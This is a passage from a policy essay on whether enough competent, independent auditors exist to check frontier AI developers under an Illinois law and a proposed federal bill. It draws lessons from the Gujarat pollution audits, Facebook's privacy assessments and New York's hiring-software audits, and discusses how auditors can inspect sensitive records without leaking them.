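None of the small evaluators could cover a whole Illinois audit. An accounting firm could lead one and bring in specialists for the technical parts, as the Act allows. But the Act also requires "experience" of working with such specialists, which could be a problem for a firm that hires its first one in December 2027. A firm that wants this work should carry out at least one voluntary audit before then.

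Proven competence is the scarcest of the three. Semafor's *New group aims to professionalize AI auditing* (2023) reported that there were only a handful of reputable AI auditing firms, and that a new association planned a code of conduct, training and eventually certification. Two and a half years later, Bos said that still no certification had broad recognition. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reported that both the companies and the evaluators say the science of evaluation is far from sufficient to ensure that AI systems always behave as intended. Licensing auditors can't supply knowledge that the field lacks. But an auditor doesn't need that science to check release dates against test records, and a buyer can judge her by ordinary professional standards.

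### How many specialists the laws would need

Nobody has an official count of the companies Illinois will cover. The state will start to produce one in 2027, when the emergency management agency must publish a list of the large developers that have filed disclosure statements. Until then any number is a guess, partly because companies seldom reveal how much computing power they used to train a model.

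Probably between 5 and 15 developers are covered. The likely candidates are Amazon, Microsoft and the six companies that signed a voluntary White House agreement on independent evaluation in September 2026: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Some of these eight may not have trained a model above the computing threshold, while large Chinese developers could also be covered if they pass it and operate their models in Illinois.

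The lower tier of the federal bill would cover much the same companies, plus a few younger ones that spend heavily and earn little. Perhaps five to seven companies would meet the much higher size thresholds of the upper tier, where a licensed verification organization (IVO) would assess adequacy. A laboratory with almost no revenue would be covered by neither law, however much it spent. Safe Superintelligence might be one, since Brundage and colleagues mention it as a developer that does not prioritise releasing products.

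The number of full-time specialists needed for yearly audits is then:

specialists = developers × hours per audit / 1,600

One person can work roughly 1,600 hours a year after holidays, training and administration. The hours per audit are unknown, because nobody has completed an Illinois audit. Suppose one takes 6,000 hours: 2,000 to check releases and test records, 1,500 for interviews and internal controls, 1,000 for security, 1,000 to examine the company's public claims, and 500 to write the report and negotiate redactions. Auditing eight developers would then take 48,000 hours, or a year's work for 30 full-time specialists.

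An IVO would work all year, so it would add many hours of auditing work. The low scenario below assumes 9,600 hours a year for each very large developer, equivalent to six people working full time, the number METR has at Anthropic. This assumption and the other inputs are invented.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers that need a compliance audit | 5 | 8 | 15 |
| Hours per compliance audit | 2,000 | 6,000 | 12,000 |
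| Specialists for compliance audits | 6 | 30 | 113 |
| Developers that need an IVO | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| IVO hours per developer per year | 9,600 | 16,000 | 32,000 |
| Specialists for IVO assessments | 30 | 60 | 140 |
| Total specialists | 36 | 90 | 253 |

The Illinois law alone would require 30 people in the middle scenario. That is about the size of Vals AI, and a large accounting firm could assemble such a team fairly easily if it could find the few rare specialists required. Adding IVOs raises the total to 90, more than METR and Vals AI have combined. The shortage objection is therefore much stronger against the upper tier of the federal bill than against the Illinois law.

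These totals assume the work is spread evenly over the year. One person can work only about 400 hours in a quarter, so if all eight developers wanted their audits done between January and March 2028, the 48,000 hours of work would take 120 specialists instead of 30. Since the Illinois Act sets no deadline for finishing an audit, auditors and developers could avoid this peak by agreeing to stagger the work.

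### Does every role need its own auditor?

Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who audits AI companies, would probably find these numbers too simple. He told Krywko that the auditors need an expert to match every development job, because otherwise nobody can audit that part of the work.

His rule doesn't necessarily make an audit longer. Suppose a developer has 20 distinct roles, from preparing data to training the model to refuse dangerous requests, and the auditor sends one expert for each. If each expert works 300 hours, the audit still takes 6,000 hours. But the rule could create a shortage of experts in a particular role. Eight audits would need 2,400 hours from experts in safety training, for example, or one and a half full-time people over a year. If all eight audits fell in the same quarter, they would need six. With only four such experts outside the developers, the audits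 would be late even if a hundred other specialists were available.

The pool of independent experts may also be smaller than it looks. Koivula and Tlaie (2025) point out in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* that some assessors will come from AI companies and still hold shares they can't yet sell. These experts might be able to audit a former employer but ineligible to do so, depending on how broadly a court interprets "financial interest".

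Chiodo's rule is too strict for a compliance audit, though. An auditor can check whether a company tested its models before release even if no one on her team could have trained them. Financial auditors don't employ a trader for every trader at a bank, although they do bring in valuation experts when the bank's assets are hard to price. An auditor of an AI company could likewise hire experts to check its public claims, such as a biologist if the company says its model can't help make a pathogen.

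His rule fits an adequacy assessment better. To decide whether safeguards will hold, an assessor must understand how the staff built them and where they cut corners, and a generalist will miss a lot of that. The Center for Democracy and Technology recommends an even wider range of expertise, including privacy, mental health and bias, in guidelines described in Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). But those guidelines are about AI evaluation in general, and the American frontier laws cover only catastrophic risk, so an Illinois auditor could do without the mental health expertise.

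### Supply or a queue

Supporters of mandates expect an audit duty to increase the supply of auditors. Andrew Freedman, whose nonprofit Fathom promotes the IVO model, told CNBC that he expects an "influx of capital". Vals AI's growth suggests that a firm with money can expand quickly, and METR raised its $71 million without any audit duty in force. Funding has improved since July 2025, when Koivula and Tlaie called the funding of independent assessors brittle. But while money can help create more audit organisations, it takes much longer to produce people with ten years of experience in pathogens or secure hardware.

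Industries have sometimes developed a supply of inspectors before any law required inspections. Koivula and Tlaie describe how, after a steam boiler exploded at a German brewery in 1865, more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure boilers. It became the first TÜV, a forerunner of the inspection bodies that now check cars and medical devices.

Medical devices are also the best-known case of a mandate that created a backlog. Before a company can sell most higher-risk devices in the European Union, a private certifier called a notified body must approve them. A 2017 EU regulation tightened the rules and made certifiers reapply for permission to work. Certificates issued under the old rules were to expire by May 2024. When the European Commission proposed extending that deadline in January 2023, it counted 36 notified bodies under the new rules. By October 2022 they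 had received 8,120 applications and issued 1,990 certificates. If nothing changed, they expected to have issued about 7,000 by May 2024, while more than 20,000 old certificates were due to expire.

The EU extended the deadline to the end of 2027 for the riskiest devices and the end of 2028 for the rest. The Commission partly blamed manufacturers that had not prepared in time, so the shortage of certifiers doesn't explain the whole queue. The extension sensibly excluded companies that had simply waited for the deadline to move. To benefit, a manufacturer generally had to apply to a notified body by 26 May 2024 and sign an agreement with one by 26 September.

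The US Defense Department faces a similar problem with its Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), a scheme to check that contractors protect sensitive information. In its 2024 rule, the department estimated that 76,598 organisations would eventually need a certificate from an outside assessor. A certificate lasts three years, so assessors would have to issue about 25,500 a year. Around 80 firms were authorised to carry out assessments when the first phase began in November 2025. Each would have to complete about 320 a year, more than one every working day.

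The department spread the requirements over three years and never expected 80 firms to do all of that at once. Outside certification is due to become a general condition of new contracts from November 2026. The department had already cut demand much more in 2021, when it decided to let most of its roughly 300,000 contractors assess themselves. The original 2020 plan would have required outside certification for all of them. The supply of assessment firms grew slowly, partly because each firm must first pass a government security assessment of its own. That requirement is reasonable for firms that will see defence contractors' secrets, but it delays when they can start work.

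Both cases show that regulators can badly misjudge the supply of assessors when they set a deadline. But they are poor guides to the size of the problem in Illinois, where assessors need to serve perhaps eight clients instead of thousands. A queue would also do less harm there, because an AI company with a late audit may face a penalty but the Act doesn't require it to withdraw its model. A medical device can't go on sale without a certificate, so a hospital may have to do without it.

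The EU's audits of nineteen online platforms are a closer match in scale. No visible queue formed, but the auditors often checked procedures where the law required them to judge risk. A shortage of specialists in Illinois could look similar. Every developer might publish a report on time, and counting the reports wouldn't reveal that the auditors had skipped what they didn't understand. Brundage and colleagues similarly worry that "asking the impossible" of auditors encourages them to cut corners.

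### What could be done about it

A later start helps only if someone uses the time to prepare. Illinois gave companies and auditors about eighteen months between signing the law and starting the audit duty. Bos sensibly proposed a study of auditor capacity, and Illinois could still commission one in 2027. Her plan to make the duty depend on that study is a worse idea, because firms would have little reason to invest in audits that might never become compulsory, and the study would then find too few firms.

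Licensing addresses doubts about auditors' competence better than it addresses a shortage of auditors. A buyer knows from a licence that an official has examined a firm's methods and staff, but licensing also keeps out anyone who hasn't passed, as the medical device rules did. Fathom argues that the federal bill would create a competitive market by licensing rival verifiers and revoking the licences of those whose work proves unreliable. The competition would depend on how many applicants can convince the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security that every element of their plan is adequate.

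The start date for IVO assessments also has a flaw. In the U.S. House of Representatives bill, the countdown begins when the Under Secretary first licenses an IVO "with capacity to accept an engagement". One IVO with room for one client would be enough. If that IVO got its licence on 1 June 2028 and no other applicant succeeded, all six very large developers in the middle scenario would have to retain a licensed IVO by 1 June 2029, and five of them would have nobody to hire. Congress could fix this by starting the countdown only when licensed IVOs have enough combined capacity for every covered developer. The bill does let the Under Secretary raise the size thresholds, which would reduce demand, but she would have to base the change on which companies pose catastrophic risk and could not justify it by a lack of auditors.

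Subcontracting makes better use of scarce specialists, because a small biosecurity group could work for several auditors without learning how to run a whole audit. The federal bill would hold subcontractors to the same rules on qualifications, conflicts of interest and confidentiality as the IVO that hired them. But if three applicants for a licence all name the same four biologists, the Under Secretary might approve three IVOs that could never work at the same time. She should ask each subcontractor how many hours it has promised in total. Brundage and colleagues also warn that it can become unclear who is responsible in teams drawn from several organisations, which is a good reason for the bill to keep the IVO liable to the regulator for the whole assessment.

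They would also increase the supply of people. Their proposed accreditation programme would have a basic tier and specialist endorsements in fields such as cybersecurity or biosecurity. People without accreditation could still do limited technical work on audits and learn on the job. They see academic researchers as a particularly promising source, since graduate students and professors often have the technical skills and could use the income. However, a graduate student who hopes for a job at the company she is auditing would have a conflict of interest. Illinois would need only 30 people in the middle scenario, so even a modest programme could meaningfully reduce the shortage by 2028.

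Auditors can also share methods. In 2024 a group of philanthropists committed about $38 million to METR and the research organisation RAND for a joint project on testing frontier models. RAND (2024) said that the two would share their methods and tools, which would make it easier for newer organisations to start. Reusing a good test takes an auditor less time than inventing one.

Fear of lawsuits could reduce the supply of auditors. According to Brundage and colleagues, auditors usually have far less money than developers and may sensibly refuse to examine the riskiest systems if one lawsuit could ruin them. Brundage and colleagues recommend carefully limited legal protection for auditors who act in good faith and follow good practice. The federal bill would shield licensed IVOs from many suits over catastrophes, but the Illinois Act has no equivalent for its auditors. Small firms might therefore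 leave the Illinois market to the accounting firms, which can better afford a lawsuit.

A public registry would at least help buyers find auditors. In September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed one law that creates a registry of evaluators and another that sets standards for IVOs, according to Jefferson Public Radio. He also asked a group of experts to recommend by November whether the state should define an adequate AI audit. Illinois could point its own developers to the California registry at almost no cost. But being listed doesn't show that a firm is competent or has staff available when a developer needs an audit.

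Illinois also needs a fallback for a company that searches in good faith but can't find a qualified auditor. The Act has none, but the attorney general could explain in advance, without a new law, how he will treat such a company. He might borrow the EU's conditions for medical devices and require an early, documented search.

Suppose a developer advertises publicly for an auditor in May 2027. Two firms refuse because they have no staff free, and a third can examine records and security but has no biologist. The developer should hire the third firm for records and security, send the refusals to the attorney general and publish a list of the parts that nobody has audited. In return it might get another six months to find a biologist. A company that started looking in December 2027 should get no extra time, and neither should one that rejected a qualified bidder because she was known to be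 strict.

### Signs of a shortage before 2028

Illinois's list of developers could show during 2027 whether the shortage is real. It will replace the guess of eight developers with an actual count, at least of the companies that file. A list of five would mostly end the worry, but auditing twenty developers would require 75 specialists, even at a moderate 6,000 hours per audit.

The number of hours an audit takes is easier to learn from a trial than to estimate. A developer could commission a voluntary audit against the Illinois requirements in early 2027 and publish how long it took and which specialists were hardest to find. Two or three such trials at companies of different sizes would be more useful than any estimate here, and they would give the auditors the experience the Act calls for.

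Brundage and colleagues want public reports on total audit capacity at least every quarter. To be useful for Illinois, these reports should count free hours by specialty, excluding auditors with disqualifying ties and hours already promised elsewhere. A total can hide a shortage in one specialty. If auditors have 60,000 free hours but only 500 are from biosecurity experts, eight audits that each need 300 biosecurity hours would be 1,900 hours short.

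The replies to developers' requests for bids would be the most direct evidence. If most developers ask by the summer of 2027 and each gets at least two bids from independent firms with named, available staff, Bos's warning will have been wrong. If qualified firms turn clients away, or the same few experts appear in every bid, she will have been right about the date, and the attorney general will need his fallback ready by January. A refusal is evidence of a shortage if the firm is fully booked, but not if the firm declines because the developer won't let it see enough.

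## Audits as an empty formality

An auditor can have the right specialists and plenty of time and still produce a report from which the public learns nothing. In her testimony for NetChoice on the Illinois bill, Bos argued that no auditor could assess compliance with terms the bill left undefined, so the audit "becomes theater".

Some people who want more oversight of AI companies also fear that audits will be empty, but they blame companies' power to choose and pay their own auditors. Brundage and colleagues warn that frontier auditing could become a "checkbox exercise" and call for urgent research into other ways of paying for it. Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, welcomes the FRONTIER Act but says it lacks truly independent verification. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, makes a similar complaint about the voluntary White House accord of September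 2026, which calls for outside assessors but doesn't define independence. Desai runs a firm that sells such assessments, so she would gain from rules that favour established assessors.

Bos argues that an auditor can't tell whether the company complied, whereas the critics argue that the auditor can tell but has a reason to keep quiet. If Bos is right, changing who pays the auditor would achieve nothing, because even a fully independent auditor would have nothing to check against. Her argument therefore counts against the mandate, at least until somebody defines the terms, while the critics' argument supports stricter rules on who hires, pays and checks the auditor.

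Bos's argument is the weaker of the two in Illinois, since two of her three examples of undefined terms aren't in the Act. She was right that AI auditors have no licensing or established oversight, but legislators could license and oversee them without dropping the audit requirement.

The two problems can also make each other worse. An auditor who wants to please a client will find it easier to excuse a delay when the client was required to act "promptly" than when it was required to act "within 30 days".

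### What a clean report tells the reader

Suppose an auditor finds that a developer released a model two days before its safety review was finished. If she reports a material deviation, the developer may hire someone else next year, and other developers may avoid her if they hear she is strict. If she decides that two days are immaterial, nobody outside the company is likely to find out. She therefore has a financial reason to be lenient even if nobody bribes her. The Illinois ban on fees that depend on the result doesn't solve this, because the developer can pay this year's fee in full and not renew the contract.

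Auditors also have some reasons to be strict. An auditor who misses a scandal can lose her reputation, and if qualified auditors are as scarce as Bos says, a developer can't easily replace a strict one. But a reputation for strictness brings in business only if clients want a strict auditor.

The effect on readers depends on how often auditors miss or excuse a violation. The following example uses two invented miss rates and assumes that 20 of 100 companies are non-compliant and that compliant companies always get a clean report.

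| | Auditors miss 10% of non-compliant companies | Auditors miss 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Compliant companies with a clean report | 80 | 80 |
| Non-compliant companies with a clean report | 2 | 16 |
| All clean reports | 82 | 96 |
| Chance that a company with a clean report is non-compliant | 2.4% | 16.7% |

The general formula, where q is the share of companies that are non-compliant and m is the share of those that auditors miss, is:

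chance of non-compliance after a clean report = qm / (qm + 1 − q)

Before seeing any report, a reader should assume a 20% chance that a company is non-compliant. A clean report from the stricter auditors lowers this to 2.4%, which is worth paying for, but one from the lenient auditors lowers it only to 16.7%, so the reader learns almost nothing from it.

Readers also can't easily tell which kind of auditor they have. If Illinois covers eight developers and each has a 20% chance of being non-compliant, the stricter auditors would still give all eight a clean report in about one year out of five, and the lenient ones in about seven years out of ten. One year of clean reports is therefore consistent with either kind, and telling them apart this way would take many years. It would be quicker to have somebody else repeat some of the auditors' checks.

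### The experiment in Gujarat

Since 1996, highly polluting plants in the Indian state of Gujarat have had to hire and pay an auditor to measure their emissions every year. As safeguards, audit teams needed a new certificate every two years, no firm could audit a plant for more than three years in a row, and firms that filed inaccurate reports could lose their certificates. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while the necessary visits and laboratory work cost about 40,000 at a typical textile plant. Presumably, some auditors had not taken all the measurements they reported.

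Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system with the state regulator. They randomly divided 473 plants into two groups of nearly equal size. One group continued to hire its own auditors. For the other, the researchers made four changes:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- They paid auditors from a central pool, at a flat rate of 45,000 rupees that covered the cost of the work.
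- They had engineering colleges repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
- In the second year, they paid auditors according to accuracy. The more accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also took unannounced readings at plants that had hired their own auditors. At these plants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed compliance. The auditors were particularly inaccurate on dust from boilers, reporting 7% of plants over the legal limit when the colleges found 59%. Auditors often reported figures just below the limit, which probably attracted less attention than very low ones.

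Under the new system, false reports of compliance fell by about 80%. If auditors rarely reported compliant readings as over the limit, the published averages imply that auditors hired by the plants missed roughly 65% of the readings that were over the limit, and auditors under the new system missed roughly 14%. The invented rates of 80% and 10% are therefore plausible.

Some audit firms worked in both groups at the same time, and they reported more violations at the plants that researchers had assigned to them. The improvement therefore didn't come mainly from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

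Plants under the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than the other group's. The difference comes partly from a few extremely dirty plants in the other group, and shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 if those readings are capped. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the limits barely changed. Duflo and colleagues think this is because the regulator saved its harshest penalties for plants far over the limit. In the year before the experiment, it cut off the water or electricity of about 10% of the plants at least once. More honest audits might have reduced pollution much less if the regulator had never acted on them.

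The four changes came as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonuses began, which suggests the bonuses helped. The researchers also argue that the changes depend on each other. Plants could undermine higher fees with side payments if nobody checked the readings. If plants still chose their auditors, auditors would still benefit from a reputation for leniency, despite the checks. This may be why the old three-year limit did so little, since an auditor who had to leave one plant still wanted to be hired by the next.

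The Gujarat experiment is strong evidence that defining the criteria isn't enough, because auditors reported false results even though the dust limit was a precise number. The experiment is weaker evidence about how well the same changes would work on AI companies. The design suits a compliance audit fairly well, because a second auditor can check a release date much as a college can measure dust again. But in an adequacy assessment, two honest assessors may disagree about whether safeguards are good enough, and a bonus for agreeing with the second assessor could just lead the first to guess what the second will say.

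### Facebook's privacy assessments

In 2012 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) settled charges that Facebook had deceived users about their privacy. The FTC's order required an independent professional to assess the company's privacy programme every two years for twenty years. Facebook chose and paid the assessor, the accounting firm PwC, although the FTC had to approve the choice. The order required the assessor to follow generally accepted professional standards, much as the Illinois Act does.

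PwC's assessment for the two years to February 2017 concluded that Facebook's privacy controls were working well enough to give reasonable assurance. In December 2015, during that period, the *Guardian* reported that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica was using data harvested from Facebook users. In 2018 Facebook admitted that the data of up to 87 million people might have been improperly shared.

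The case shows that an assessor can report favourably on a company despite a very serious failure, but it does not show that payment was the cause. PwC tested the controls against criteria that Facebook's management had set. If those criteria did not adequately cover what outside developers did with the data, a well-paid assessor with no interest in keeping the client could have reached the same conclusion. An Illinois auditor would face a similar risk, because she too would check a company largely against its own document.

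In 2019 the FTC imposed a $5 billion penalty and stricter rules on Facebook. The assessor must now gather her own evidence instead of relying mainly on management's statements, and must report to an independent committee of the board. The FTC can also remove her. Facebook still pays for the assessments. In 2023 the FTC said that the new assessor had identified several gaps and weaknesses in the company's privacy programme. The new rules alone may not explain those findings, because the assessor and the level of public scrutiny had also changed. Still, this is some evidence that a company can pay for an audit and get a critical report.

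### New York's missing audits

Under New York City's Local Law 144, the more basic problem was that few employers visibly published an audit at all. The city has enforced the law since July 2023. An employer that uses certain software to screen job candidates must have an independent auditor test it for bias by sex, race and ethnicity, and must publish a summary of the results.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had student investigators search the websites of 391 employers. The students found 18 audit reports. The law applies only to software that substantially assists or replaces human judgment, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs does. An outsider who finds no report therefore can't tell whether the employer broke the law or wasn't covered by it.

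The city did little to check compliance. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller reported that the responsible city agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases at the same companies. The agency had relied mainly on complaints, but a rejected candidate may never learn that software was involved.

A missing audit would be easier to notice in Illinois, because the Act covers few companies and most of them are well known. Revenue is also easier to check than the influence of software on a hiring decision. A developer might still claim that its models fall below the computing threshold, and outsiders would struggle to disprove this. The state should therefore ask likely developers why they haven't filed a disclosure statement, instead of waiting for someone to complain.

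### What the American texts include

Neither American text includes the whole Gujarat package.

| Change in Gujarat | Illinois Act | Federal bill: compliance audit | Federal bill: IVO assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers assigned the auditor at random | The developer chooses | The developer chooses | The developer chooses a licensed IVO |
| A central pool paid a flat fee | The developer may pay, but not according to the result | Same as Illinois | The text has no clause on fees; regulations must cover conflicts of interest and funding |
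| Colleges repeated a random 20% of readings | No repeat checks | No repeat checks | The Under Secretary may order a new assessment to reproduce or validate findings |
| More accurate auditors earned more | Nothing similar | Nothing similar | An IVO can lose its licence if models it verified fall short |

The Illinois General Assembly's ban on financial interests would stop an auditor from owning the developer's shares, but it may not stop her firm from selling the developer other services. Desai gives the example of an assessor who reviews safety controls that her firm helped design. The Act doesn't expressly require the audit report to list the firm's other contracts with the developer.

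The Act also has no rule on dismissing an auditor. A developer could see a critical draft in October, end the contract and hire a more accommodating firm in November. The duty to publish begins when the developer receives the audit report, and the developer could argue that a draft doesn't count. The public would then see only the second firm's report. Legislators could close this gap by requiring a developer to announce any dismissal within a few days, publish its reasons and let the auditor reply. Until then, the new auditor could ask the previous one why the contract ended and describe the answer in the report.

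The upper tier of the U.S. House of Representatives bill offers better protection. The government gets the IVO's report at the same time as the developer, so the developer can't hide a finished report by changing IVOs. The Under Secretary must revoke an IVO's licence if a material change compromises its independence from the AI industry, and IVOs must report their sources of funding and revenue.

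Independence from the industry will be hard to define when the industry pays the fees. International ethics rules for accountants require safeguards when a firm repeatedly earns more than 15% of its fees from one publicly important client. Perhaps six companies would need an IVO. A specialist IVO that served all six equally and had no other business would get nearly 17% of its income from each. A strict 15% cap would therefore exclude specialists and favour large accounting firms, for which one AI audit is a small part of revenue. But those firms have many other services to sell to the same developers.

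The Under Secretary's power to order a repeat assessment comes closest to the checks in Gujarat. But she doesn't have to use it, and if she uses it only after an incident, she will learn little about ordinary assessments. The regulations could require her to have a random part of every IVO's work repeated each year. Congress would also get a yearly report from the Government Accountability Office, its own audit agency, on how independent IVOs are and what threatens their independence. That report could reveal a pattern of developers switching to lenient IVOs, but it would not correct any particular assessment.

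### Paying from a pool

A legislature that wanted to follow Gujarat more closely could collect a fee from every covered developer, pool the money and have a public body assign the auditors. Developers would still bear the cost, but they could no longer reward a lenient auditor with another contract. The federal bill already requires large developers to pay fees that cover the cost of registering them, so the government would have a way to collect the money.

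Taxpayers could fund the audits instead, which would also cut the link between the client and the fee. But a future legislature could then weaken the audits by cutting the budget, perhaps after the companies lobbied for it. A fee fixed in law would be somewhat safer.

Random assignment would be harder with eight developers than with hundreds of textile plants. If only three firms qualify and one has a conflict of interest, the body assigning auditors has only two to choose from. It might also send an auditor without a biologist to a company whose main risk is biological weapons. It would first have to define the expertise each audit needs, then choose at random among the firms that have it. The fee would have to vary with the size of the job, because a flat fee would encourage auditors to cut corners at the most complicated companies.

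Developers could reasonably worry about political abuse. An administration could assign a hostile auditor to a company it disliked, or a lenient one to a company it favoured. Publishing the list of eligible auditors and drawing names from it in public would make either abuse harder to hide.

More modestly, Illinois could also let each developer hire its auditor for one non-renewable three-year term and require the attorney general's approval for any dismissal. The auditor would then lose nothing by criticising this client in the first or second year. She might still want other developers to find her easy to work with, which is a good reason to repeat some of her checks as well.

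Pooled payment has good experimental evidence behind it but very little political support. As of 2013, Duflo and colleagues knew of no enacted reform anywhere that had fundamentally changed the incentives of third-party auditors. Three former chairmen of the US Securities and Exchange Commission had testified in favour of making companies change auditors regularly, but Congress didn't adopt even that.

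### Evaluators who work inside the company

Changing who pays may do little to make evaluators more independent when they work inside a developer for months, as METR's researchers have begun to do at Anthropic. METR is funded by donations, so it has no fee to lose, but it needs access. If an evaluator publishes a harsh report, the company may close her account or invite a different group next time. Even if the company would never do this, she may soften her wording in case it might.

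Daily contact can also change her judgment without any threat. She eats lunch with the safety team, learns how hard they work and hears their explanation for every delay before she sees the evidence. She may hope for a job there. Duflo and colleagues cite psychologists who argue that auditors can't stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests. The Gujarat results suggest that better incentives can make auditors more honest, but those auditors spent only about three days a year at each plant, so we can learn little from the experiment about an auditor who has worked in the building since spring.

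Moving evaluators between companies every year or two would limit these ties, but it would remove people just as they begin to understand a company's systems. The evaluator's organisation could instead keep her at the same company and have a colleague who has never worked there review her evidence and sign the conclusions. Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods for people who move between AI companies and audit roles in either direction. Banning an evaluator from joining a company for a year after she evaluates it would make her less tempted to try to impress it in the hope of a job, but would also make some good researchers refuse the work.

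### Who audits the auditors

After the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board in 2002. The board decides which firms may audit American public companies, inspects their work, investigates misconduct and imposes fines. Brundage and colleagues use it as the model for the "auditor of auditors" they propose for frontier AI. Until one exists, they suggest that AI companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers fund independent reviews of audit quality and publish the results.

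The accounting board didn't change who pays auditors, and its record is mixed. Its staff found that auditors had too little evidence for their opinions in about 46% of the audits they reviewed in 2023. The staff deliberately look for risky audits, so the rate across all audits is probably lower. The inspections exposed weak work that investors couldn't have seen, but more than twenty years of them had not ended the problem.

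There would be so few AI audits that the inspector could check part of every one. Suppose an auditor has examined 60 promises at a developer and wrongly passed six of them. An inspector who picks 12 at random and goes back to the original records has about a 75% chance of picking at least one of the six. If the auditor had wrongly passed only one promise, the chance would be 20%. The inspector would therefore miss many isolated errors but catch habitual leniency fairly often, and the auditor wouldn't know in advance which 12 to be careful about.

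The inspector would need the auditor's working papers. The federal bill requires IVOs and very large developers to keep each assessment's supporting materials for at least five years and show them to officials on request. The Illinois Act exempts audit working papers from public records requests if they reach the state, but it doesn't require auditors to keep them or hand them over. A developer can fix this in its first contract by requiring the auditor to keep her papers for five years and letting a second firm, chosen by someone other than the developer, check a random fifth of her findings.

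## Trade secrets and security

If a second firm repeats some of an auditor's checks, the auditor's leniency is harder to hide, but more outsiders gain access to the developer's records. A rival that learned the developer's training methods could skip years of research, and a thief who copied a model's weights could run the model with its safeguards removed.

Surprisingly, three trade association letters against the Illinois bill leave out trade secrets and security: CCIA's *SB 315- Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (Veto Request)* (2026), from the Computer and Communications Industry Association; NetChoice's *Testimony in Opposition to Illinois SB 315* (2026); and a letter from the Consumer Technology Association, CTA (2026). All three came after legislators added protocols for protecting proprietary information, a change the news site Capitol Wolf reported in May. The associations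 may have thought the protocols dealt with the problem, or that the shortage of auditors was a better argument.

They have raised the issue in other states. CCIA argued of New York's RAISE Act that making developers justify their redactions was "less effective than not requiring developers to disclose" trade secrets, cybersecurity information and other confidential material. CTA (2025) told California's governor that "privacy risks" were among the problems with the audits in SB 1047, and that it had major concerns about the audits in SB 53. The best argument for their position is that nobody can undo a leak. A company can get a mistaken audit report corrected, but it can't make a rival forget a training method or recover every copy of a stolen model.

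An audit could expose a developer's trade secrets in three ways. The auditor could leak what she sees or be hacked, the published report could reveal too much, or documents that reach the government could become public. The developer can limit leaks through the auditor's working conditions and limit what the report reveals through redaction, but it depends on public records law to keep the government's copies private.

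### What an auditor needs to see

*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) ranks the information an auditor might want by how sensitive it is. The paper covers a company's own audit department, but the ranking works for outside auditors too. Organisation charts and policies carry little security risk. Written procedures carry more, because an attacker who knows how a control works can plan around it. Interviews and incident records are more sensitive still, and technical material such as model weights and system logs is the most sensitive.

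The table applies this ranking to an Illinois compliance audit. The last two columns are inferences from the duties in the Act.

| Material | Harm if it leaked | Does a compliance audit need it? | Safe way to inspect it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | A thief could run the model without safeguards, permanently | No. The auditor needs to know who could reach the weights | Check access records, and query the model on the developer's own servers |
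| Security design | Attackers would learn where the defences are weak | Partly, because the framework must describe how the developer protects unreleased weights | A security specialist reads the plans on-site and takes no copies |
| Results on dangerous capabilities | Details could help someone build a weapon or show a thief which model to steal | Yes for dates, scores and thresholds; rarely for the model's answers | One specialist reads the full results, and the rest of the team sees the scores |
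| Training methods | Rivals would get expensive research for nothing | Rarely, unless the framework makes a promise about training | The developer shows the relevant extract and answers questions |
| Release decisions | Embarrassment, lawsuits and early news of products | Yes | The auditor reads minutes and approvals on-site, without unrelated product plans |
| Incident logs | Unfixed flaws and customers' data | Yes | The auditor gets a full list of incidents, chooses which files to open, and reads them with customers' names removed |

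A compliance auditor does not need most of the information that would be most harmful if leaked. The auditor does need release decisions and incident logs, which are also the records most likely to embarrass the company. A developer that cites security as its reason for withholding approval minutes should have to explain how an attacker could use them.

An adequacy assessor needs more access, especially if she tests the model herself. Brundage and colleagues would at least let auditors send a model prompts and read its answers, with generous limits on the number of prompts. To be more confident, auditors may need to see the probabilities the model assigned to other possible answers, inspect its internal activity, or train it further to see whether a dangerous ability appears. Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to test versions without safeguards, to learn what the model could do if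 the safeguards failed. A developer can allow much of this on its own computers, so an assessor can study a model in depth without taking a copy of its weights.

The shallowest level of access is called black-box, the deepest white-box, and anything in between grey-box, but evaluators and companies don't always mean the same thing by these terms. RUSI (2026), a British defence and security think tank, has published a paper on securing outside access to frontier AI. According to a listing on the site Smart Thinking, the paper recommends a shared vocabulary for levels of access and giving evaluators only the access and data they need, for a limited time, without letting security concerns block safety-critical evaluations.

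### Reading without taking

Suppose a developer promises in its safety framework that no more than 40 accounts can download an unreleased model. An auditor reads the access list in a locked room at the developer's office, on a computer with no internet connection. She counts 212 accounts, because a backup server had copied its permissions from an older system and nobody had noticed.

On-site review protects the developer's list of accounts well, because an auditor can count the accounts without taking the list away. But the review takes time and requires travel, and the developer may learn what she is looking for. If she works on a company computer, the developer's staff can see which incident files she opened and prepare their explanations before she asks. Brundage and colleagues want secure testing environments to stop the developer from watching or influencing the tests. For document review,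 a third party could keep the computer's activity log and open it only if somebody suspected a leak.

Limits on notes are more awkward, because an auditor who can't write anything down has to remember 212 account names, and no colleague can check her count. It would be better to let her take full notes but keep them in the building, in an encrypted file that only she can open. She takes away a hash, a short code calculated from the contents of the file. The code reveals nothing useful about the notes, but if anyone alters the file, the new code won't match hers. The developer could still destroy the file, so the contract should treat that as a refusal of access.

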